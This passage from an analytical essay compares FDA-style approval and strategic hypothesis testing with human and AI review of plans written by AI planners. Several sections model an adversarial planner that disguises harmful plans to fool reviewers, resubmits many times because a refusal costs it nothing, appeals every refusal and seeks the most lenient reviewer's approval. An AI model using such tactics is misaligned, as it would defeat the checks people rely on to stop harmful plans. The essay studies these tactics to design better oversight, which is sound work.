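Reviewers can instead estimate the chance of each failure that a disaster would require and multiply these chances, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. This lets them use data on minor failures, which are more common than disasters. But they may overlook a way for the plan to fail, or treat failures as independent when they have a common cause. The 1975 study of American reactors left a hundredfold range for the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island. In the example here, a range from one in a million to one in 10,000 would include both chances low enough for the reviewer to be lenient and chances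 high enough to require strictness.

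## Does strictness help more when the proposer wants bad proposals approved?

In the example of 1,000 plans, the reviewer's strictness did not affect which plans were submitted. But drug companies consider their chances of approval before they apply, so a stricter test can deter them from submitting good proposals as well as bad ones. Statisticians and economists call the study of these responses strategic hypothesis testing.

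### How a strict test deters bad proposals

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug brings in $5 million on average, for an expected loss of $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, it brings in $50 million on average, for an expected profit of $40 million.

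In the second case, companies with useless drugs will apply. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. On average, one of the 20 passes, and the effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, so 56% of approved drugs are useless. If the regulator switches to a test that passes only 0.5% of useless drugs, testing a useless drug costs $10 million and brings in an average of $5 million, so these companies don't apply.

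The stricter test also makes effective drugs less likely to pass. If the trial's results follow a normal distribution, a trial of the same size would pass only about 46% of effective drugs, down from 80%. A company could restore the 80% rate by enrolling about 90% more patients.

In general, let C be the cost of the trial, R the reward for approval and α the chance that a bad proposal passes. The test deters bad proposals if αR is no more than C, or:

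α ≤ C / R

Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who does not know how many applicants have useless drugs and wants to guard against the worst case should meet this condition. In the $1 billion example, C/R is 1%, so tightening the test from 1% to 0.5% deters no more applicants with useless drugs and only loses more of the effective drugs. If approval is worth five times the cost of the trial, the limit is 20%, and a 5% test is stricter than deterrence requires.

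They also calculated what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
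| A stronger result in one trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

These figures matter for the FDA's decision to accept one trial by default. If the agency requires two trials, testing a placebo is profitable only when approval is worth more than $80 billion. If it accepts one trial at the usual 2.5% standard, and that trial costs $25 million, testing a placebo is profitable when approval is worth more than $1 billion. The agency still wants supporting evidence, which would raise that threshold. Comparing the two rules by their error rates alone therefore makes dropping the second trial look better than it is.

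Real companies have other reasons not to bluff. Patients may sue, insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with weak evidence, and the company's reputation may suffer. But companies seldom know that a drug is useless, and many are taking a gamble.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) analyse such gambles in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. An unsure company applies if its expected income covers the cost of the trial, so any company that applies must have some minimum confidence in its drug. In the example where approval is worth $100 million, a company will apply if it sees at least a 7% chance that its drug works. If every applicant were only 7% confident, 47% of approved drugs would be useless, even though the same test deters any company that is certain its drug is useless. Deterrence therefore works better against proposers who know that their proposals are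 bad than against those who are unsure.

Shi and colleagues calculate that if trials cost $200 million, at most 0.25% of drugs approved under the two-trial rule would be useless when an effective drug earns $1 billion, and at most 13.5% when it earns $50 billion. They suggest that the FDA could consider a looser standard for less profitable drugs.

### Good products that never apply

A regulator that cares only about deterring bad products may not notice the good ones it deters. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count it as an error when a company with an effective product never applies, just as when the regulator refuses one. In their model, each company has a belief about how effective its product is, and decides whether to apply and how many patients to test. A larger trial gives an effective product a better chance of passing but costs more. The regulator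 anticipates these choices and sets α to minimise a weighted sum of these errors and mistaken approvals.

Their main result concerns a critical threshold, the value of α at which a company would break even by applying with a product exactly as good as existing treatments. Such a product passes with probability α however many patients the company tests, so the company would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is therefore the total cost of applying with that trial divided by the revenue from approval, which is again C/R.

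At any threshold stricter than the critical one, companies with bad products would lose money by applying, so none of them do. Making the test even stricter stops no more bad products and only loses good ones, because more of them fail or never apply. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one. It may be looser if the regulator is willing to approve some bad products to gain more good ones.

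A regulator who looks only at the products submitted can misjudge a looser test. Suppose that under a strict test, companies submit 40 of 100 effective products and 36 pass, so the regulator refuses 10% of the effective products it sees. Under a looser test, companies submit 80 and 60 pass, so it refuses 25%, yet 24 more effective products reach patients. These numbers are invented, but Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where many products were only slightly better than existing ones. Companies submit such products when the test becomes easier, but the products often fail it.

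Hossain and colleagues estimated the critical threshold for real drug markets from public figures. For cancer drugs, they put the median fixed cost at $648 million. The critical threshold is between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug that will earn about $5 billion. It falls to 5% at about $13 billion, within the range they give for a typical cancer drug's lifetime revenue. For heart drugs, a median fixed cost of $141 million and median revenue of about $3.6 billion give a threshold of about 4%. They conclude that the conventional 5% threshold suits a drug with roughly the median revenue in its category.

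That match is weak evidence that 5% is the right standard. Companies may choose which drugs to develop, and how to price them, so that they make a profit under the existing rule. The fixed costs also include earlier research, which a company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the final trial. If we count only the final trials, which Bates and colleagues assume cost $50 million, the critical threshold for a $13 billion drug is about 0.4%.

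A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every drug. One strict enough to deter companies from submitting useless drugs with huge markets will shut out effective drugs for rare diseases, which earn much less. Hossain and colleagues reply that a looser threshold would do little harm, because a useless drug would rarely earn so much once doctors saw that it did not work, but Seidman gave reasons to doubt that doctors would notice.

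Bates and colleagues propose a test that does not need a single threshold. The company chooses a licence that limits its profit according to the trial's results. The regulator accepts any licence under which a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. A company with an effective drug would then choose an ordinary test with α equal to C/R, even if the regulator did not know what the drug was worth. The FDA does not limit drug companies' profits, so it could not use this method under its present rules. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes another procedure, which lets a regulator without the applicants' private information achieve the same trade-off between the two errors as the best test designed with that information.

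### When applying becomes more expensive

In Carpenter and Ting's model (*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, 2007), wrongful approvals increase when applying becomes more expensive, even if the higher cost deters bad applicants, because the regulator also changes its behaviour.

The company in their model knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and then apply or withdraw. A stronger product meets the regulator's standard after one success, while a weaker one needs two. The regulator can deter the worst products, but it cannot screen out those just below its standard, because their results look the same as those of products just above it.

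The regulator therefore approves only some of the doubtful applications, just few enough that a company with a weaker product gains nothing by applying. Suppose such a product would earn $100 million and applying costs $20 million. The company breaks even if the regulator approves 20% of doubtful applications. If applying costs $40 million, the regulator can approve 40%. The share of weaker products among these applications stays the same in the model, so the regulator approves weaker and better products twice as often. A higher application cost therefore makes each of these applications more likely to be wrongly approved and less likely to be wrongly rejected.

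The model also predicts that the regulator's errors depend on the company's size. A small company that applies after little testing may only be trying to save money, so the regulator is suspicious and wrongly rejects more of its good products. If the company keeps paying for tests it can barely afford, this suggests that it is confident in its product, and the regulator becomes more likely to approve its bad products.

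Carpenter and Ting tested some of these predictions on FDA approvals by looking for signs of a wrongful approval, such as later changes to a drug's warnings or its withdrawal in another rich country. Among drugs that large companies had tested for a long time, those from more experienced companies showed fewer such signs, as the model predicts. The evidence on drugs with short testing was mixed, and one sample contained only 18 drugs. On one of their measures, shorter review times also went with fewer wrongful approvals. That fits the model if the 1992 user-fee law made applying less burdensome overall, but other things changed in those years too, including the technology for detecting dangerous drugs.

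They could not test their predictions about wrongful rejections, partly because most drugs approved abroad eventually win approval in the United States too. Companies had tested 16,723 drugs on people but had submitted only 2,789 of them (16.7%) to the FDA. Many of the others probably did not work, but the data do not show how many were good drugs that companies would have submitted under a looser standard.

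### A planner that pays nothing for a refusal

A drug company loses millions when its trial fails, but an AI planner may lose nothing when a reviewer refuses its plan. If this loss, C, is zero, then α, the chance that a harmful plan passes, must also be zero for the review to deter an adversarial planner. Profit licences fail for the same reason, because they would have to prevent a bad proposal from earning anything.

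Short of that, stricter review only forces the planner to make more attempts. If each harmful plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If the chance is 0.5%, 200 attempts give almost the same result.

Refusals could still deter a planner that had something to lose, such as the chance to submit more plans. Suppose people stop using the planner after its first refusal, and that getting a harmful plan approved would serve its goals nine times as well as continued use. It would then hold back only if the plan had less than a 10% chance of being approved. In practice, people may not know an AI system's goals, in which case they cannot tell how strict to be.

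Such a rule would also usually force people to stop using a fallible planner within its first three plans, because strict review refuses 365 of the 1,000 plans even when the planner is not trying to mislead anyone.

When a reviewer refuses a plan, the people who rely on the planner do lose the time they spent preparing it and waiting for an answer. If strict review refuses 30% of good plans, these people may stop asking for plans with small benefits. Strictness could then discourage good proposals without deterring any harmful ones.

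### A thousand plans, some of them disguised

Strict review may catch more of an adversarial planner's harmful plans than lenient review does, even if it does not deter the planner. Suppose the planner makes its 100 bad plans look good, so that strict review stops 70% of them instead of 95%, and lenient review stops 40% instead of 80%. The 900 good plans are unchanged, and each still brings a benefit of 10.

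| | Strict review | Lenient review |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 630 | 855 |
| Bad plans approved | 30 | 60 |
| Net benefit | 6,300 − 30H | 8,550 − 60H |

Strict review is now better than lenient review once H, the harm from one bad plan, exceeds 75, down from 150 with a fallible planner. The threshold halves because strict review now stops 30 more bad plans than lenient review does, instead of 15. But if H is above 210, even strict review does more harm than good, so people should not use the planner at all. With a fallible planner, that limit was 1,260.

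Strictness helps more in this example only because the disguise works better against lenient review. If strict review stopped 50% of the disguised plans, it would approve only ten fewer bad plans than lenient review. It would then be better than lenient review only when H was above 225, and at that level both would do more harm than good, so strict review would never be the best choice.

A different test might do better than either. One that stopped 70% of the bad plans but only 5% of the good ones would be worth 2,250 more than strict review whatever the value of H, and the planner would be worth using until H reached 285. An adversarial planner can therefore justify stricter review, a different test or not using the planner at all, depending on how much harm its plans could do and which tests it can fool.

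The example may overstate the benefits of review. Since the planner loses nothing when a plan is refused, it might submit 200 bad plans in every 1,000 instead of 100. Strict review would then do more harm than good once H was above 93. A planner that chooses its harmful plans may also do more damage with each one than a planner that makes honest mistakes, so H could be higher too.

### What if the reviewer is wrong about the planner?

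A reviewer may have to choose without knowing which kind of planner wrote the plans. The next table shows how much the reviewer would lose per 1,000 plans by assuming the wrong kind, compared with the best choice for the actual planner. It is better to assume an adversarial planner when the probability of one is above the value in the last column.

| Harm from one bad plan (H) | Loss if a fallible planner is treated as adversarial | Loss if an adversarial planner is treated as fallible | Probability that justifies assuming an adversary |
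|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 750 | 750 | 50% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| 300 | 4,800 | 2,700 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 23,700 | 5% |

When H is 100, lenient review is best for a fallible planner and strict review is best for an adversarial one, and mistaking either planner for the other loses the same amount. When H is 200, strict review is best for both, so confusing them makes no difference.

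If H is 300 or more, a reviewer who assumes the planner is adversarial will not use it at all. If H is 300 and the planner is only fallible, people lose a net benefit of 4,800, so the reviewer should reject the planner only if it is more likely than not to be adversarial. If H is 1,000, a fallible planner's plans have a net benefit of only 1,300, while trusting an adversarial planner would lose 23,700. A 6% chance that the planner is adversarial is then enough to justify not using it.

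Drug regulators can misjudge applicants in a similar way. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulations, a trial costs half of a company's wealth, and approval brings in two and a half times the cost of the trial. The better companies believe their drugs have a 70% chance of working. If they are indifferent to risk, they will apply only if the test passes at least 16% of useless drugs. If they are highly averse to risk, that threshold rises to about 24% by the same formula. A regulator who mistook highly risk-averse companies for risk-neutral ones and set the test to pass 20% of useless drugs would receive no applications, even from the better companies.

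## Does the drug-approval argument carry over to plans written by AI?

Critics of the FDA count the patients who died while good drugs waited for approval. Good AI proposals are already waiting too, mostly because there are too few people to check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

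### Checking is already a bottleneck

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

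The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. The backlog may also be growing without research having slowed, if scientists are testing more hypotheses than before but thinking of new ones even faster. The loss depends on how many of the waiting hypotheses are good, which nobody knows until someone tests them.

Software security provides more detailed evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws. Outside firms check some of the findings, and Anthropic reports flaws to each program's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. These are the figures for 2 November.

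| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check. That leaves about 28,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had checked and no maintainer had received. If the firms' confirmation rate of 94% held for these, nearly 27,000 would be real.

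The security company VulnCheck doubts that rate. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports how the maintainers of one program, curl, responded to 34 findings from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet judged nine. If six out of 25 judged findings were typical, only about 7,000 of the waiting flaws would be real. But the two rates measure different things, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if the maintainers already know about it or do not plan to fix it.

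VulnCheck also counts only the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, whereas Anthropic's own total is 629. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own software.

Maintainers cannot rely on Claude alone to tell them which reports to read first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

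Letting AI systems install their own fixes would also be risky. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to fix six serious flaws and found that the models rarely fixed one completely. Some fixes blocked only some possible attacks, and others changed how the program behaved. The flaws were unusually complicated and newer models may do better, but the results show why maintainers still want to read a fix before they accept it.

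### How often do AI reviewers reject good work?

AI systems can also do the checking. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured the errors six AI models made in judging 1,036 short programs, of which 424 were labelled correct and 612 faulty. Each program came with a written description of what it should do. In one condition the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain it and propose a fix.

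| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, first count | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Correct programs rejected, after rechecking | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Faulty programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the initial count, the reviewers seemed far more likely to reject good programs than to accept bad ones. Farrag then examined the rejected programs more closely and found 39 more with real faults that the standard tests had missed. For 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had correctly named the fault. Anyone who measures wrongful rejections by submitting proposals believed to be good therefore needs to check that they are.

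The lower figures depend partly on what counts as a fault. Some programs fail only at the limits of the numbers a computer can store. If these programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

Asking for a fix may increase rejections because AI models' answers tend to follow the premise of a request, and this one implies that something needs fixing. Suppose ten of every 100 programs are faulty. After rechecking, the longer request leads to about two more wrongful rejections per 100 programs and stops only 0.02 more faulty ones. Judged on the verdict alone, the longer request would be worthwhile only if a faulty program did about 100 times as much harm as a correct one did good. But it also produces about nine fixes that pass the tests, which may be worth the two extra wrongful rejections.

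AI reviewers have become less likely to reject good code. In the earlier study that Farrag repeated, older models rejected 41.9% of supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The newer models, scored the same way, rejected 14.9% and 20.3%.

Most plans are harder to judge than a short program. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers. The best AI system for astrophysics missed 29% of the errors in that field, and the best for machine learning missed 19%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. These results suggest that wrongful approvals may be a bigger problem than wrongful rejections when AI systems review long documents, although a system that misses one error in a bad paper may still reject it.

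### Another plan is often available

When the FDA refuses a drug, patients may wait years for another that works as well. An AI planner can offer an alternative within minutes, so the only losses from refusing a plan are any delay and any amount by which the next acceptable plan is worse, which favours stricter review.

The threshold formula can include these alternatives. Let V be the net benefit that people can expect if the reviewer refuses this plan and considers others. Approving the plan is then better when:

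p > (H + V) / (H + B)

If a good plan brings a benefit of 10, a bad one does harm of 40 and there is no alternative, a plan is worth approving only if it is more than 80% likely to be good. If the alternatives are worth 8 on average, that threshold rises to 96%.

This works only if the next plan has a better chance of approval. If a reviewer refuses 30% of good plans at random, the chance of refusing three in a row is less than 3%. But a reviewer who refuses every plan that is too complicated to check will refuse the next complicated plan too. If only a complicated plan can solve the problem, people lose the whole benefit however many alternatives the planner writes.

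### More plans than reviewers can read

The speed of AI planners is also a reason for leniency, because a reviewer who checks each plan carefully gets through fewer of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans from a fallible planner, strict review was better than lenient review once H, the harm from one bad plan, exceeded 150. Suppose that lenient review takes one hour per plan and strict review takes two. The reviewer has 1,000 hours and more plans than they can read, and unread plans do not go ahead.

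Strict review then covers only 500 plans and has a net benefit of 3,150 − 2.5H, while lenient review still has one of 8,550 − 20H. Strict review is better only if H is above about 309, roughly double the earlier figure. If unread plans go ahead anyway, the shortage of reviewers leads to wrongful approvals instead.

More accurate planners may reduce reviewers' work less than one would expect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who searches a draft that may contain one error and stops when further searching no longer seems worthwhile. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, making the planner ten times as accurate saves only about 12 minutes of checking per draft, provided the more accurate planner's drafts are still worth checking.

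The model also suggests that trusting a planner too little is safer than trusting it too much. A reviewer who thinks the planner is ten times as accurate as it is spends about 12 fewer minutes checking, but the extra errors leave people 33.5 minutes worse off overall. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo found a similar effect of too much trust in an experiment with an AI reviewer. When told that the writer of some briefs had a tenth of its true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

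Reviewers can save time more safely if the planner indicates where it may be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on financial documents and calculated how much of their output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If a tool did not state its confidence, the person would have to check everything. If it cited sources and stated its confidence, checking the least certain 49% was enough in all but three of 20 cases.

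### Harm that spreads or cannot be undone

A harmful drug mainly injures the people who take it, and a regulator can stop its sale. A bad AI plan could harm many people besides those who chose it, for example by releasing a dangerous virus from a laboratory, and nobody could recall the virus. The case for strict review is much stronger for such a plan than for almost any drug.

Some plans are easier to reverse than a medical treatment. If a company dislikes the results of a new delivery schedule, it can return to the old one the next day, whereas a patient may have to live with a drug's side effects for years. A reviewer who applied drug-style caution to every plan would probably be too strict with plans like the delivery schedule and too lenient with plans that are harder to reverse than a treatment.

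### The same mistake in every plan

The FDA's mistakes about different drugs are mostly independent, but plans from the same AI model may all contain the same error. If each of 1,000 plans has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about ten will be bad. If all 1,000 rely on one assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that none fails for that reason and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten bad plans in both cases. But 1,000 simultaneous failures could do more than 100 times as much damage as ten, because people may have no working system left to fall back on.

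An AI reviewer may also make the same mistake as the planner. In one of Ahuja's tests, the answer key was wrong. Two models were marked wrong for giving the right answer, while a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key.

Shared errors are a reason to be especially strict with the first plans from a new model, since a mistake found there can be corrected everywhere. Once people have tested an assumption thoroughly, they can more quickly review later plans that rely on it.

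Wrongful rejections can be shared too. When the FDA refuses a drug that Europe approves, Americans can learn from Europe's experience with it. But if thousands of companies used the same AI reviewer and it wrongly refused a certain kind of plan, there might be no company whose experience could reveal the mistake.

### Plans that nobody can test in a trial

Before the FDA decides on a drug, it usually sees how the drug affected hundreds or thousands of patients. Many plans, such as one for merging two hospitals, will be carried out only once, and the reviewer has to judge them mainly by reading them. Some AI proposals are easier to test. As Hall explains, people can check a mathematical proof against formal rules but have to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

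A lack of evidence does not always favour refusal, because it leaves the reviewer close to what they already believed about the planner. If 900 of 1,000 plans are good and the reviewer cannot tell which, approving them all is best when H is below 90, and refusing them all is best when H is above 90. With the strict review in the earlier example, people could benefit from the planner until H reached 1,260. When H is between 90 and 1,260, people without a useful test have to refuse 900 good plans to avoid 100 bad ones, and only a better test would change that.

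### Going around the reviewer

Drug regulators have help enforcing their decisions. Carpenter and Ezell note that insurers generally pay only for recognised products and that drug enforcement agencies look for unauthorised ones. Even so, some people treat themselves with supplements or home-grown cannabis. Review of an AI plan may be much easier to avoid, since an employee might only have to carry out the plan without submitting it.

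Suppose that strict review is so frustrating that people carry out 200 of the 1,000 plans without submitting them. The reviewer lets through four bad plans from the 800 submitted, but the other 200 include 20 bad ones. People therefore carry out 24 bad plans, compared with 20 under lenient review if nobody avoids it. They also carry out only 684 good plans, compared with 855. Strict review is therefore worse however harmful a bad plan is.

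In this example, strict review stops more bad plans than lenient review only if people bypass strict review for less than about 16% of plans. The limit would be lower if people most wanted to hide the riskiest plans. A reviewer who cannot prevent people from bypassing review therefore has a reason to be more lenient, or at least faster.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell discuss government approval of AI models, but most of their concerns apply to plans too. They think approval works for drugs partly because a drug is a well-defined product with fairly well-understood risks.

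An AI model is harder to define than a drug. Developers can retrain it after approval or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much they can change before the model becomes a new product. This also makes evidence harder to combine, because a finding about one version may not apply to the next. A written plan is easier to define, but the agents carrying it out may have to depart from it when circumstances change.

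The risks of AI are also harder to estimate. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and have methods for measuring how often it occurs. With AI, experts may be unable to assign probabilities to the dangers they know about, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover only what people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. For a reviewer of AI plans, both p and H in the threshold formula may likewise be little more than guesses.

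Refusing to allow an AI model's release also might not prevent harm, because someone could steal the model and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval before they train a model. Enforcing that could be difficult if many small laboratories could build powerful models, or if developers moved to countries with looser rules. Regulators might still detect the largest projects by how much computing power they use.

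Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They would start with lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report test results and accidents, and use the experience to develop standard tests. US drug law developed similarly. From 1906 the government could remove harmful drugs from sale, but it did not review drugs before they went on sale until the 1930s. In 2026 the US government went straight to blocking two AI models, without publishing its evidence.

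Reporting rules are useful only if someone enforces them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

They also acknowledge that learning gradually has a serious weakness, because the first catastrophe might be impossible to recover from. This risk could justify stricter rules from the beginning, but they warn against adopting the most restrictive rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

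### How much delay is safety worth?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed delay against risk for technologies that could transform or end human life. He argued that delaying the settlement of space would lose an enormous number of possible future lives every second, but that reducing the risk of extinction matters more. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would waste only a small part of what they could support, whereas human extinction would waste all of it. Ten million years is 1% of a billion, so a utilitarian should accept an even longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

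Kazman's argument about drug delays does not work on this scale. A patient who dies waiting for a drug loses the rest of their life, but a civilisation that starts spreading through space ten years late loses almost none of its future. Bostrom's conclusion depends on giving possible future people as much weight as people alive now. Anyone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody will consider extinction a much smaller loss, and so have less reason to accept a long delay.

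In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the effects on people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a cure for ageing and disease. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would live another 1,400 if superintelligence provided those cures. Developing it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

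That figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years, from 40 to 80, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could wait until it was safer. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

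The two arguments differ widely on how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise let people live another 1,400 years, waiting a year benefits people now alive if it reduces the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Under the 2003 argument, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough, which is far too small for any reviewer to detect.

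Few AI plans involve stakes like these. Refusing a plan to reorganise a warehouse has no noticeable effect on the risk of human extinction or the search for a cure for ageing, so the ordinary threshold formula is enough. Bostrom's earlier argument applies to a plan that could cause or prevent extinction, and the later one to a plan whose delay would hold back treatments for everyone. In both cases the reviewer would need to estimate how much safer another year of checking would make the plan, and there is no track record to base that estimate on.

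## How can wrongful rejections be reduced without approving more bad plans?

To reduce wrongful rejections without approving more bad plans, a reviewer needs a test that separates good plans from bad ones more accurately. Moving the approval threshold alone reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans from a fallible planner, each of the 900 good plans brings a benefit of 10, and each of the 100 bad plans does harm of 150.

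| | Strict review | Lenient review | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans blocked | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Bad plans blocked | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Good plans approved | 630 | 855 | 810 |
| Bad plans approved | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Net benefit | 5,550 | 5,550 | 7,350 |

At this level of harm, strict and lenient review do equally well. The better test rejects as many bad plans as strict review but 180 fewer good ones. It would be worth using if it cost up to 1.8 more per plan than strict review.

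Publishing refusal letters and slipping known-good proposals in among those under review can show a reviewer where a test goes wrong. Drug regulators have also tried to reduce wrongful rejections directly. Some of these attempts improved the test, but others only lowered the approval threshold or shortened the wait.

### Combining reviewers

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of combining reviewers in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one reviewer can approve it. Let g be the chance that one reviewer approves a good plan and b the chance that the same reviewer approves a bad one. If n reviewers judge independently, the chances of approval are:

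| Rule | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| All must approve | gⁿ | bⁿ |
| Any one can approve | 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ | 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ |

Requiring every reviewer's consent therefore reduces wrongful approvals, and letting any single reviewer approve a plan reduces wrongful rejections. In the next table, each reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The last column uses a majority vote, a rule that Sah and Stiglitz covered in later work on committees.

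| | One reviewer | Both of two | Either of two | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 90% | 81% | 99% | 97.2% |
| Bad plans approved | 20% | 4% | 36% | 10.4% |
| Net benefit of 1,000 plans | 5,100 | 6,690 | 3,510 | 7,188 |

With two reviewers, either one should be able to approve if the harm from a bad plan is below about 51, and both should have to approve if it is higher. A majority vote of three reviewers reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, so it is a better test and not just a different threshold. The third reviewer has to read only the 194 or so plans on which the first two disagree.

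Adding a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of one AI model may give the same verdict on every plan, in which case the second copy adds nothing. Reviewers built on different models, or with access to different information, would help more.

An appeal works like the rule that either reviewer can approve, since the second reviewer reads only the plans the first refused. In the example, the first reviewer refuses 90 good plans and 80 bad ones. An equally accurate appeal reviewer would approve 81 of those good plans, for a gain of 810, but also 16 of the bad ones, for a harm of 2,400. Appeals are worthwhile here only if the second reviewer is more accurate. If that reviewer approved the same 81 good plans but only 5% of the bad ones, the harm would be 600 and the net gain 210.

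An adversarial planner would appeal every refusal. If any one of five independent reviewers could approve a plan, and each approved 20% of harmful plans, a harmful plan would have a 67% chance of approval. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to 0.03%, but if each reviewer approved 90% of good plans, only 59% of good plans would pass. Requiring unanimity also gives little protection if the same disguise fools every reviewer.

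### Recognising another regulator's approval

A country that accepts foreign approvals in effect lets either regulator approve a drug. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has relied on assessments from seven counterparts, including those in the United States, the European Union and Japan, to decide on some applications within 60 or 110 days. It can still refuse an application that a counterpart has approved. In 2015 Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Lee proposed giving the FDA 30 days to decide on drugs that certain other countries had approved, but Congress did not pass their bill.

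Recognition would probably change few verdicts. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared American and European decisions on 107 applications and found that the two agencies agreed 91% to 98% of the time. Most of the benefit would come from avoiding a duplicate review.

Such close agreement also suggests that a foreign approval adds little independent evidence, because regulators usually study the same trials. Vioxx was on sale in more than 80 countries before its maker withdrew it. In 1960, a rule that admitted any drug sold in West Germany or Britain would have brought thalidomide to American pharmacies. That example somewhat overstates the risk of recognizing foreign approvals, since Britain did not yet review medicines before sale, but it shows that a country needs to choose carefully which regulators to trust.

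For AI plans, the equivalent would be to accept a plan that another organisation's reviewers had approved. The other organisation's results would be more useful than its verdict, because they show what happened when people carried out the plan. An adversarial planner could submit its plan to the most lenient reviewer and then use that approval everywhere else. Accepting outside approvals is safer if they only shorten the next review, or if they come only from reviewers who have caught disguised plans in tests.

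### Provisional approval

The FDA grants accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence such as shrinking tumours, as it did for RP1. This gets good drugs to patients sooner, and a larger trial should later identify the bad ones.

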